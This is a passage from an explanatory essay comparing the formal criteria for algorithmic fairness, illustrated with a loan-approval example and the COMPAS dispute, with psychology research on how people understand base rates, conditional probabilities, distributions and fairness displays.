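# Human judgements of fairness and the formal criteria for fair automated decisions

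## The formal criteria and the claim that people do not think in them

The usual way to check whether a statistical model approves and refuses loans fairly is to sort applicants into groups, by sex or ethnicity for instance, and compare what share of each group got a loan and how often the model refused people in each group who would have repaid one. Computer scientists have turned such comparisons into formal criteria, which are mathematical conditions that decisions must meet to count as fair. Most of these criteria require some rate to be equal across groups. Algorithmic fairness, the field that studies them, also deals with hiring, bail, medical care and university admissions.

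Applicants, loan officers and the public reach their own verdicts on the same decisions, mostly without a formula. A fairness judgement is a verdict that a decision, or a way of deciding, is fair or unfair. It may concern distributive fairness, which is fairness in who receives which benefits, burdens or errors. It may also concern procedural fairness, which is fairness in how somebody reaches the decision, including the information they use and the chance to be heard. A lender can refuse the right people and still violate procedural fairness by never telling them why. In *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) observe that the formal work concentrates on distributive fairness. They also make the stronger claim that people do not judge fairness mathematically at all, and that this can keep a system of people and algorithms from working as well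 as it might.

### Two groups of a hundred applicants

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants, of whom 50 in group A and 20 in group B would repay. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome being predicted, so the base rates here are 50% and 20%. The model predicts who would repay from information such as income and past debts, and it makes mistakes. In each group, it approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of the people who would not.

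Every applicant falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix. A true positive is an approved applicant who would repay, and a false positive is an approved applicant who would not. A false negative is a refused applicant who would repay, and a true negative is a refused applicant who would not.

| | A: approved | A: refused | B: approved | B: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 40 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
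| Would not repay | 10 | 40 | 16 | 64 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 32 | 68 |

Four rates come out of these counts. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The true positive rate is the share selected among people who truly qualify, and the false positive rate is the share selected among people who do not. Precision runs the other way: among the people selected, it is the share who truly qualify. Write $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay, $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval and $G$ for the group, and the main criteria look like this:

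| Criterion | Condition | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$ | 50% | 32% | fails |
| Equal opportunity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$ | 80% | 80% | holds |
| Equalized odds | equal opportunity, and the same equality for $Y=0$ | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | holds |
| Predictive parity | $P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=B)$ | 80% | 50% | fails |

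So one and the same model passes two tests and fails two others.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, compares selection rates and ignores who would repay. The four-fifths rule, from American employment law, is a looser version. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the rule as treating a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Fairness researchers now apply the rule well outside employment. The lender's ratio is 32 to 50, or 64%, and group B would need 40 approvals to reach 80%.

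Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by picking good borrowers carefully in group A and approving people at random in group B, as long as the approval rates match. It also rules out a perfect model, because a lender who could foresee every repayment would approve 50 people in A and 20 in B. Hardt and his co-authors proposed equalized odds instead, which a perfect model always satisfies, and equal opportunity, a weaker form that protects only those who would repay the loan. They argue that their approach also shifts the cost of poor prediction onto the lender, who then has a reason to collect better data on the group it predicts badly.

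Predictive parity compares repayment rates among approved applicants. Borrowers repay 40 of the 50 loans in group A (80%) and 16 of the 32 in group B (50%). A loan officer who kept records would notice that approved applicants in group A are more likely to repay.

Many models put out a score in place of a yes or no, and for scores the matching idea is calibration: among people with a score of 70%, about 70% have the outcome. As a fairness criterion it must hold within every group,

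$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=B) = s$$

for each score $s$. Calibration and predictive parity sound like the same thing, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity once somebody sets a cut-off. If the cut-off is 55% and most approved applicants from A score around 90% while most from B score around 60%, every score is honest and the two precisions still differ.

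Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, set groups aside and start from pairs of people. Their criterion, individual fairness, requires that similar people receive similar treatment. Let $d(x,y)$ measure how far apart two applicants are for the purpose at hand, and let $M(x)$ be the probabilities of the various outcomes for applicant $x$. The condition is

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

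where $D$ measures the gap between two sets of probabilities. For a plain approve-or-refuse decision, under the simplest choice of $D$, two applicants who are 0.1 apart may differ in their chance of approval by at most ten percentage points. The trouble is $d$. Dwork and her co-authors imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they count the justification of any such measure among the hardest parts of their framework. Nothing in the loan example can settle whether the model meets individual fairness, because the table holds no information about which applicants resemble each other.

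The group criteria in the table need no such measure, but this limits what they can distinguish. Hardt and colleagues call a test "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint statistics of decision, outcome and group. All four criteria can be checked from the eight inner cells of the table of counts, regardless of whether the model used income or postcodes. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations can produce identical statistics but differ in what seems intuitively fair, in which case no oblivious test can tell them apart.

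### Why the criteria conflict

One might hope that a better model would pass all the tests at once. With unequal base rates no useful model can. A perfect one fails demographic parity, and one that approves some bad borrowers along with the good cannot satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. The reason is elementary. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, $t$ its true positive rate and $f$ its false positive rate. Out of the whole group, a share $pt$ would repay and gets approval, and a share $(1-p)f$ would not repay and gets approval anyway. So

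$$\text{precision} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

For group A that is 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 80%. For group B it is 0.16 divided by 0.32, or 50%. The formula is easier to read as odds, with good loans set against bad ones:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

Equalized odds makes the last factor the same for both groups, here 4. The factor before it is the odds of repayment among all applicants, which are 1 to 1 in group A and 1 to 4 in group B. Approved applicants therefore repay at 4 to 1 in A and at 1 to 1 in B. Changing $t$ and $f$ by the same amounts in both groups will not close that gap. Precision is equal only if the base rates are equal, the model never approves a bad borrower, or it never approves a good one. Chouldechova derived the same relation in a form solved for the false positive rate and used it to show that predictive parity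 and equal error rates cannot both hold when base rates differ.

If the lender wants 80% precision in group B too, and still wants to approve 16 of B's 20 good borrowers, it can approve only four of B's 80 bad borrowers. The false positive rate in B then drops to 5%, against 20% in A. Predictive parity and equal opportunity now hold, but equalized odds fails, since a bad borrower from A is four times as likely to get a loan as one from B. Approvals in group B fall from 32 to 20, which takes the lender further from demographic parity. This outcome also requires a more accurate model for group B than the lender has. With the present model, a stricter cut-off would cost some good borrowers their loans as well.

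Demographic parity clashes with equalized odds for a similar reason. The selection rate is $pt + (1-p)f$, or $f + p(t-f)$. If both groups share $t$ and $f$, their selection rates differ by the difference in base rates times $(t-f)$. Here that is 0.3 times 0.6, or 18 percentage points (50% versus 32%). The selection rates are equal only when the base rates match or when $t = f$, and a model with $t = f$ is useless because it approves good and bad borrowers equally often. Bargh (2026) analyses this clash in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* and notes that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted statistical parity. He asks anyone who plans to enforce it to check the base rates first.

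Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved the central result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: scores must be calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome must get the same average score in both groups, and people who do not have the outcome must also get the same average score in both groups. The last two conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

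A short calculation shows why. Suppose good borrowers average a score of $x$ in both groups and bad borrowers average $y$ in both. Calibration forces the average score of a whole group to equal its base rate, so $p = px + (1-p)y$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{y}{1-x}$$

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so the base rates must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect ($x=1$ and $y=0$). In the loan example, calibrated scores for approved and refused applicants would be 80% and 20% in group A, and 50% and about 6% in group B. Good borrowers would then average 68% in A and 41% in B, so B's good borrowers would look much riskier than A's even though the scores are accurate.

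The theorem also has an approximate version, in which the conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the result applies to a panel of human experts just as it does to an algorithm, so a lender cannot avoid it by going back to loan officers.

Researchers have found some limited ways around the result. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey of the responses by one of the theorem's authors, describes models that can pass some cases to a person. If the cases the model keeps have equal base rates, all the criteria can hold for those cases, but somebody still has to decide the rest. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed, since people may behave differently once they know how a classifier will treat them.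 This can remove the statistical conflict, but it leaves a trade-off between statistical fairness and fairness in the incentives that people face. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), no finite list of criteria can certify fairness, because groups can always differ in some respect that the list leaves out. Approximate fairness remains possible, though it requires larger compromises as the difference in base rates grows.

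### The COMPAS dispute

Much of the interest in these results comes from a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. A company then named Northpointe sold it. Defendants answer a questionnaire and receive a score from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the following two years. Unlike in the loan example, "positive" here means reoffending, so selection is a burden and a false positive harms the person.

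ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who reoffended, 28% of Black defendants had a low score, compared with 48% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased. Northpointe replied that the right test was predictive parity, and the score did well on that test. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended.

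Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova put the base rates in these data at 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants, and with precision about equal across the groups, the formula above means that the error rates cannot also be equal. However, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled its two-year sample, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from the correct 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main complaint still stands.

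Northpointe also held that the score serves its customers well, and they are mainly judges. ProPublica replied that the score looks very different to a defendant it wrongly marks as a future criminal. A judge wants to know how often people with a given score reoffend, which precision measures, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a bad score anyway, which is the false positive rate. The maxim of treating like cases alike cannot settle the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that "like" can mean alike in score or alike in what people go on to do, and each reading supports one party. The same entry reports a more radical objection from Green and Hu, who think that calling a clash between statistics an impossibility of fairness confuses measures of fairness with fairness itself.

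### The argument of Dolata and colleagues

Green and Hu's complaint is about what fairness is, whereas Dolata and colleagues make an argument about the people who judge it. They reviewed the literature on algorithmic fairness and identified its underlying assumptions. Their abstract gives the number of articles as 310, but their methods section accounts for only 280, with 166 from four conferences and 114 from a wider search across disciplines. Two of the assumptions they find in the technical work are that notions of fairness translate into mathematics without loss and that every fairness problem is a problem of distribution. They discuss these two in a paragraph that combines three claims without separating them. The claims need separate evidence because any one of them could be true while the others are false.

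They first claim that people deal poorly with mathematical formalisations, especially where distributions are involved. Their only citation for this is Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book on the psychology of judgement, and they name no experiment from it. That is thin support for a claim on which so much depends, although a good deal of research bears on it. Applied to the lender, the claim would mean that people shown the table of counts misread it, for example by taking "80% of B's good borrowers get a loan" to mean that 80% of B's loans go to good borrowers.

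They then say they think fairness judgements are highly unlikely to involve calculation, because a sense of fairness lies at the heart of being human. Earlier in the paper they cite studies in which primates stop working when others get more for the same effort, and brain research that places responses to fairness in an evolutionarily old region. This evidence does not clearly support their view, since an ancient, emotional capacity can still follow a rule that somebody could write down. In that earlier passage they themselves suggest that primates "may have a built-in fairness calculation mechanism", and that algorithmic fairness could look like an attempt to discover it.

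The word "calculation" is also ambiguous. The claim may be that people do not consciously work out rates when they call something unfair. That is very probably true, but it does little damage to the formal criteria. Someone who had never heard of precision might still call the lender unfair in just those cases where precision differs between the groups, and predictive parity would then describe that person's judgements well. The claim may instead be that no formal criterion matches people's verdicts, however they reach them. This would be far more serious for anyone hoping to build a fair model by equalising a rate, but poor arithmetic is no evidence for it. Nor does skill with numbers show that a person's verdicts match a formal criterion. A trained statistician can read the table perfectly and still object to the lender because it never gave the applicants a hearing.

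The last claim concerns the system as a whole. Dolata and his co-authors describe people and algorithms as continually adapting to each other. Staff change how they work around the tool, and developers retrain or alter it as decisions and rules change. Dolata and his co-authors argue that this mutual adaptation can suffer if the technical side works in mathematics and the people do not. That can prevent joint optimisation, which means designing the human and technical parts together so that the whole system works as well as possible. They present this only as a possibility that requires attention, and offer no experiment or case to support it.

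This is also the claim that leaves the most room for other factors. Developers might ask people which outcomes they accept and fit a criterion to the answers, in which case nobody outside the technical team needs to think in formulas. Loan officers might adjust to a model by watching what it does, case by case. Agreeing on a formula also would not guarantee that the two sides work well together. Morgan and Pass (2018) proved in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* that a classifier that satisfies equalized odds can give a rational decision-maker a reason to treat the groups differently. With the lender's model, for example, approved applicants repay four times in five if they come from group A but only half the time if they come from group B, so an officer who knows this has a motive to overrule the model's approvals in group B.

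## How well people understand proportions, conditional probabilities and distributions

An officer can act on that difference only if she notices it, and the figures that usually come with a model make it easy to miss. If she is told that the model approves 80% of B's good borrowers, she may conclude that 80% of B's approved applicants will repay, when the true figure is 50%. Psychologists call this mistake confusing a conditional probability with its inverse. A conditional probability is a share of some narrower set of people. Here, the same 16 borrowers make up 80% of B's 20 good borrowers but only 50% of its 32 approved applicants.

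In group A, swapping the two conditional probabilities still gives the right figure, because both are 80%. A person who swaps them will therefore think that approvals are equally reliable in both groups and that the model meets predictive parity.

Base-rate neglect also leads to the same wrong answer. Someone may know that the question is about approved applicants and still reason that, because the model classifies 80% of good borrowers and 80% of bad borrowers correctly, 80% of approvals must be correct. This ignores how many bad borrowers there are. Group B has 80, and wrongly approving a fifth of them produces 16 bad loans, as many as the good ones. A reader who is told that the model satisfies equalized odds can't tell how far to trust an approval without also knowing the base rates.

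People can also be wrong about how large a group is. Demographic parity is often described in terms of a group's share of the applicants. If group B makes up a tenth of the applicants, it should receive a tenth of the loans. Anyone who believes that B makes up a quarter of the applicants will see a tenth of the loans as discrimination against B.

### Base rates and the wording of the problem

The classic demonstration of base-rate neglect is in Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). Participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the chance that each described an engineer. Half believed that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half believed the reverse. Their average estimates were 55% with 70 engineers in the pool and 50% with 30. By the rules of probability, the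 odds should have differed by a factor of more than five. If a sketch had a 50% chance of describing an engineer in the pool with 30 engineers, it had about an 84% chance in the pool with 70. Participants used the base rate correctly when they had no sketch, so they understood it but neglected it once they had a description of a person. A loan officer reading an applicant's file is in much the same position.

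Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued in 1995 that much of people's difficulty with conditional probabilities comes from how psychologists word the problems. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives their version of a well-known problem about breast screening. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have breast cancer, and 80 of those 100 test positive. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 also test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, or about 7.8%. The older wording gave the same facts as percentages, saying that 1% of women have cancer and that the test detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags about 9.6% of healthy women. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's experiment, students worked through 15 problems of this type. They reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problems used percentages and 46% when they used counts.

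Counts of this sort are called natural frequencies. For group B, the percentage version says that 20% of applicants would repay and that the model approves 80% of those who would and 20% of those who would not. To find the precision, a reader has to work out

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2} = 50\%$$

In the natural-frequency version, 20 of 100 applicants would repay and 16 of them get a loan, while 80 would not repay and 16 of those also get one. The share of approved applicants who would repay is now 16 out of 16 + 16, which is easier to work out because the counts already include the base rate. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* attributes this to natural frequencies keeping the structure of the sample and showing which people belong to which larger set. Using whole numbers is not enough. "The model approves 20 out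 of every 100 bad borrowers" is also a count, but it omits the base rate, and fairness reports tend to express error rates this way.

Later work suggests that the effect is real but smaller than it looked in the first experiment. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which 4% of people solved such problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, so about three quarters still failed with the better format. Weber and his co-authors found that many people who failed had converted the counts back into probabilities and then failed at the harder calculation, apparently because school had taught them to handle such problems that way.

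*Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* reports similar results. Almost no participants interpreted a prenatal test result correctly from percentages, while almost 30% did from natural frequencies. They nonetheless rated the two versions about equally useful. A lender that asked customers whether its fairness report was helpful would therefore learn little about whether they had understood it.

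Training improves people's reasoning about conditional probabilities far more than changes in wording do. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes 160 gynaecologists, of whom 21% could infer the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram from conditional probabilities. After they learned to translate the probabilities into natural frequencies, 87% could. Doctors don't represent the public, but they are a fair comparison for loan officers, whose employers can send them on a course. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, found that natural frequencies also help in problems with several pieces of evidence and in problems with more than two possible answers. An editorial on this research, *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, adds that pictures of the counts in a grid help most among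 patients who are weak with numbers. Psychologists still argue about why these methods work, but Brase and Hill (2015) note in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* that there is much less dispute about how to build a problem that people can solve.

### Distributions and group shares

Dolata and colleagues single out distributions as what people handle worst. A distribution is how often each value occurs, for example how many applicants in a group score 60%, how many score 70% and so on. Distributions matter for fairness because, even when a score is calibrated, its precision above a cut-off depends on how the group's scores are spread.

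Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, tested 619 people recruited online. Each participant saw 100 numbers between 1 and 10, at 0.6 seconds per number, as if drawn from a bag of numbered ping-pong balls, and then predicted what numbers another 100 balls would show. Some participants answered by stacking 100 virtual balls in ten columns, in effect drawing the distribution. Others answered direct questions like those usually used in surveys, such as what value the 11th or the 90th ball would have if all 100 were ordered from smallest to largest.

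The people who drew did much better than those who were asked directly. When Goldstein and Rothschild read the same quantities off the drawings, 49% were exactly right, compared with 26% of the direct answers. The average error was 0.94 with the drawings and 2.09 with the direct questions. People who were asked directly also showed the overconfidence that psychologists often report. Their ranges should have covered 80% of the balls but covered between 48% and 65%, while the ranges taken from the drawings covered about 82%.

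Part of the gap comes from confusion about the questions. About 60% of the people asked them gave answers that could not all be right, such as a lower value for the 75th ball than for the 50th. Even without these people, the direct answers had an average error 26% larger than that of the drawings. Goldstein and Rothschild think people probably carry an accurate picture of what they have seen but distort it when they have to state it as a statistic.

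This is good evidence against a general inability to grasp distributions, but the conditions were favourable because participants saw every number and there were only ten possible values. A loan officer also sees her cases one at a time, but she never finds out whether the people she refused would have repaid, so she never sees half of the table of counts. Urminsky's *Misestimating Probability Distributions of Repeated Events* also reports errors that persist when the question format changes. Participants judged how often a repeated event would turn out each way, such as the number of heads in ten coin flips. In every format, they expected too many extreme results and too few moderately unusual ones, and experts did the same to a lesser degree. The two findings are compatible because remembering a spread of values one has seen is a different task from working out the spread that chance would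 produce.

Errors about group shares look at first like ignorance or prejudice. Across many countries people say that immigrants and religious minorities are far more numerous than they are. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, point out that people make the same errors about things nobody fears, such as the share of dots on a screen that are white. They overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones. Landy and his co-authors explain this as a sensible response to uncertainty: a person who is unsure of a figure moves it towards what is typical. In their model, someone who perceives a share $p$ states an estimate $\hat{p}$ such that

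$$\log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} = \gamma \log\frac{p}{1-p} + (1-\gamma)\log\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the odds of a typical share, and $\gamma$ is the weight the person gives to her own perception. When $\gamma = 1$, she states exactly what she perceives.

Suppose, for illustration, that $\gamma$ is one half and a typical share is 50%, so that $\delta = 1$. A group that makes up 10% of applicants has odds of 1 to 9. The square root gives odds of 1 to 3, so the person from earlier, who sees the group get a tenth of the loans and takes this for discrimination, would say that it makes up 25% of applicants. She could have perceived the group's size accurately and still said this. By the same rule, she would put group B's base rate of 20% at 33%, so the 32 approvals in group B would look about right to her, although only 20 people in the group would repay.

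Landy and colleagues fitted the model to two large surveys. One asked 11,527 people in 14 countries to estimate the shares of various groups, and for 95 of the 98 shares the average estimate erred in the direction the model predicts. The typical error was 17 percentage points before they allowed for the rescaling and 6 points after. In the other survey, in which 38,339 Europeans estimated the foreign-born share of their country's population, the error fell from 9 points to 5. Allowing for the rescaling also reversed the direction of some errors. In the first survey, the average estimate of the immigrant share was too high in every country, but in most countries it was lower than the model predicts for a group of that size.

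The model assumes that people had the right figures in their heads, and a good fit does not prove that they did. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) applied the same account to Americans' estimates in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*. Kardosh and Sklar (2026) replied in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* that some of the error arises earlier, in perception and memory. In their experiments, people who saw sets in which 45% of the faces were Black put the share above 50%. Moving an estimate from 45% towards a typical minority share, which is below half, can't raise it above half. People also overestimated the share of Black faces by more than the share of white faces when each was 25%.

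That last comparison has been disputed since Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues published it. In *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) objected that people overestimate rare marbles as well as rare faces, and that the case for a social cause rested on a single experiment. Kardosh and Sklar now cite a preregistered replication and accept that social factors and a general tendency to overestimate rare things probably both contribute.

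Under either account, the practical remedy for anyone who publishes figures on a lender is to print the group's relative size next to its share of the loans. It is less clear whether this would change anyone's verdict. Kardosh and Sklar report that people who learned the true share of a minority became more supportive of diversity policies. But when YouGov, the polling company, corrected Americans' beliefs about group sizes, it found very little effect, if any, on their policy views.

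### Whether people understand a fairness rule

Unlike the experiments above, *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) tested people's understanding of fairness criteria. The researchers presented each criterion as a rule that a manager must follow, without algebra or any mention of algorithms. For demographic parity, the rule required women's share of the job offers to equal their share of the applicants, and likewise for men. Participants then answered nine questions that tested whether they could apply the rule, including whether it always lets the manager send offers only to the most qualified applicants (it doesn't).

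The first study had 147 participants and covered only demographic parity, in stories about hiring, staff awards and lollipops for school art projects. The average score was 6.2 out of 9 and did not depend on the story. The second study had 349 participants, who all read about hiring. Saha and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to demographic parity, equalized odds or one of two versions of equal opportunity, and added pictures to the explanations. One version required equal rates of false positives, meaning unqualified people who get offers, and the other required equal rates of false negatives, meaning qualified people who don't.

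In the second study, people's answers to the nine questions were only weakly related to one another. Cronbach's alpha measures this, and is high when people who get one question right tend to get the others right too. A common minimum is 0.7. Alpha was 0.71 in the first study and 0.38 in the second. Saha and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that fitted worst, separately for each rule, and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. This left eight questions for equalized odds, seven each for demographic parity and the false-positive rule, and four for the false-negative rule.

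Two of the nine original questions offered four answers and the other seven offered two, so guessing would give an average score of about 0.44 on the full set and between 0.38 and 0.44 on the shortened sets. The adjusted mean was 0.53, so the average participant knew only a little about the rule.

Scores were lowest for the false-negative rule, 0.11 below demographic parity after adjusting for education. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because the four questions kept for this rule include both four-option questions, so guessing earns about five percentage points less than on the demographic parity questions. Saha and colleagues also offer a plausible explanation based on participants' written responses, which showed that several could not see why a manager would reject qualified candidates at all. This seems to be a problem of wording. A lender that refuses 20% of good borrowers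 in each group approves the other 80%, so the false-negative rule is the equal opportunity criterion from the loan example, stated in terms of refusals instead of approvals. Saha and colleagues did not test the positive wording, which might well be easier to understand.

Scores varied about as much with education as with the rule. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 0.14 higher than people who had not finished high school. In the first study, people who felt sure of the rule scored higher, but in the larger second study, confidence was unrelated to score.

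Half of the participants in the second study said they had answered partly or wholly from their own ideas of fairness, despite instructions to use only the rule. Those who mixed the rule with their own ideas scored 0.47 on average, against 0.58 for those who said they had used only the rule. A low score may therefore mean that a participant didn't understand the rule, or that they couldn't set aside their own view of fair hiring. Saha and colleagues favour the first explanation, because the people who departed from the rule were also worse at explaining it and disliked it less.

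People who understood the rules better tended to like them less. In the second study this correlation was only 0.11, too weak to predict much about any individual. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule also see its trade-offs. They also worry that the people who understand a rule least may be the least likely to protest against it.

### Tables, dashboards and scores

Saha's participants had to work from a rule stated in words, whereas Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) gave people the counts from a confusion matrix, using ProPublica's data on COMPAS, in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices*. In a preliminary survey of 102 people, 98% had trouble with terms such as "true positive" and "false negative". One interviewee asked whether "positive" meant that the defendant was high risk or had reoffended.

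For the main experiment, 483 people who had never come across a confusion matrix answered 11 questions and earned a bonus for correct answers. Some saw the standard matrix. Others saw one with plain labels, such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended", or the same plain labels in a tree diagram, a bar chart or a flow chart. Tree diagrams and bar charts brought no significant overall gain over the plain table. The average numbers of correct answers for the other displays were:

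| Type of question | Standard matrix | Plain labels | Flow chart with plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a count (4 questions) | 2.75 | 3.58 | 3.68 |
| Comparing counts and working out percentages (4) | 2.63 | 2.86 | 3.16 |
| Predicting for a new defendant (3) | 1.27 | 1.74 | 2.07 |
| All 11 | 6.65 | 8.18 | 8.91 |

Plain labels were easy to add and a large improvement overall. But their gain was too small to be statistically reliable on the middle row, which matters most for fairness. Two of that row's four questions ask what percentage of the people who did not reoffend had a high-risk label, and what percentage of the people with a high-risk label did not reoffend. The first is the false positive rate, which ProPublica complained about. The second is 100% minus precision, Northpointe's measure. Shen and colleagues scored these two questions together with two easy comparisons of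 counts, so the exact failure rate on percentages is unknown, but people with plain labels still missed more than a quarter of the questions on that row. The flow chart, which shows where each set of people starts and ends up, helped somewhat, but people did not find it easier to understand than the table.

People still make mistakes when newer tools report fairness directly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made parole decisions with the help of an AI system and a display of its bias. They correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and the group it harmed 60% of the time. The paper calls this a high degree of understanding, but it still means that people failed to identify the harmed group 40% of the time.

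Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built a dashboard with human resources specialists and tested it on 35 professionals in that field and 35 job seekers. The dashboard shows four measures of fairness for a system that suggests vacancies, along with an overall score. The median score on a test of understanding rose from 39.6% to 43.2% after people used the dashboard for 15 minutes. Most of the test was about the overall score and how the measures feed into it, so it is a harsh test of whether someone understands a selection rate. Still, the professionals did no better than the job seekers.

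The simpler task was to name the group that the system treated worst. Of the 70 people, 42 succeeded and another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women". Time spent on the task predicted success, but understanding did not. The dashboard displays the worst scores prominently, so people can identify the right group without knowing what the score measures. This is enough for them to raise an alarm, but it won't help them choose between equal opportunity and predictive parity. People who were already familiar with fairness measures felt they understood the tool much better, yet their test scores were hardly higher. Specialists can misread the measures too. Verheyden and colleagues suggest that people might mistakenly take a high impact ratio as a sign of fairness, but that reading is correct, because this is the ratio that the four-fifths rule requires to be high enough.

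A single score can be just as hard to understand. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026) reports on a proposed tool that rates the wildfire risk of homes in Los Angeles County. Participants wanted to know what "72/100 High Risk" meant, and 53% preferred a colour band, while 27% preferred a number. A score of 72 could mean a 72% chance of fire, a rank among other homes or a number of points, and calibration applies only to the first. A colour band is easier to understand, but it hides the figure needed to check calibration.

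Counts can also mislead people if the display does not explain what they count. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), a privacy tool showed users how many people matched the details in their post, so a higher number meant they were harder to identify. One participant saw 100 and thought it meant a 100% chance of being identified.

Some displays leave out the base rate, so even careful readers can't take it into account. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), 85 people compared models and favoured equal accuracy across groups both when the groups performed equally and when they weren't told how the groups performed. Their preference in the second case doesn't by itself show whether they think accuracy should be equal when base rates differ.

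### How much a better format can fix

How much of the difficulty comes from the format depends on the task. In word problems, changing the format raises the share of correct answers from 4% to 24%, which removes about a fifth of the failures. With tables of counts, replacing the standard matrix with a plainly labelled flow chart reduces the average number of wrong answers by about half, from 4.35 to 2.09. A lender that wants the public to check its model should therefore publish the table of counts first, in plain words, and the percentages later.

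The remaining difficulty is mostly with conditional rates, where a person has to pick the right group to divide by, and with working out what a rule permits. Saha's participants had plain wording, worked examples and pictures, but still scored only a little above guessing. Instruction can reduce this difficulty too, given how much the gynaecologists improved with it, but few members of the public will have had such training when they give their opinion of a lender.

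Dolata and colleagues are thus right that many people misread these formalisations, but wrong to treat distributions as the main cause. People reproduced a distribution rather well when they could see the data and draw the answer. Confusion between "80% of good borrowers get loans" and "80% of loans go to good borrowers" is more persistent, and it does the most damage when researchers ask people to choose a criterion. Someone who confuses the two may pick equal opportunity because she wants approved applicants in both groups to be equally likely to repay, and the researchers will record a preference she does not hold.

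## How people judge who should get what

To keep misread percentages from affecting the results, researchers can tell people everything relevant about a group of recipients, then ask them to divide something among the group. They have done this with fruit, incomes, prize money and cancer tests. People whose answers depart from a formula may have made a mistake, reacted to the wording of the question, or followed a coherent principle that the formula leaves out. Their answers count against the formula only in the last case.

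### The same fruit as a need, a taste and a belief

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) had applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two men, Jones and Smith. In one version, doctors have found that Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's body gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. Both men care only about the vitamin, and they can't trade afterwards.

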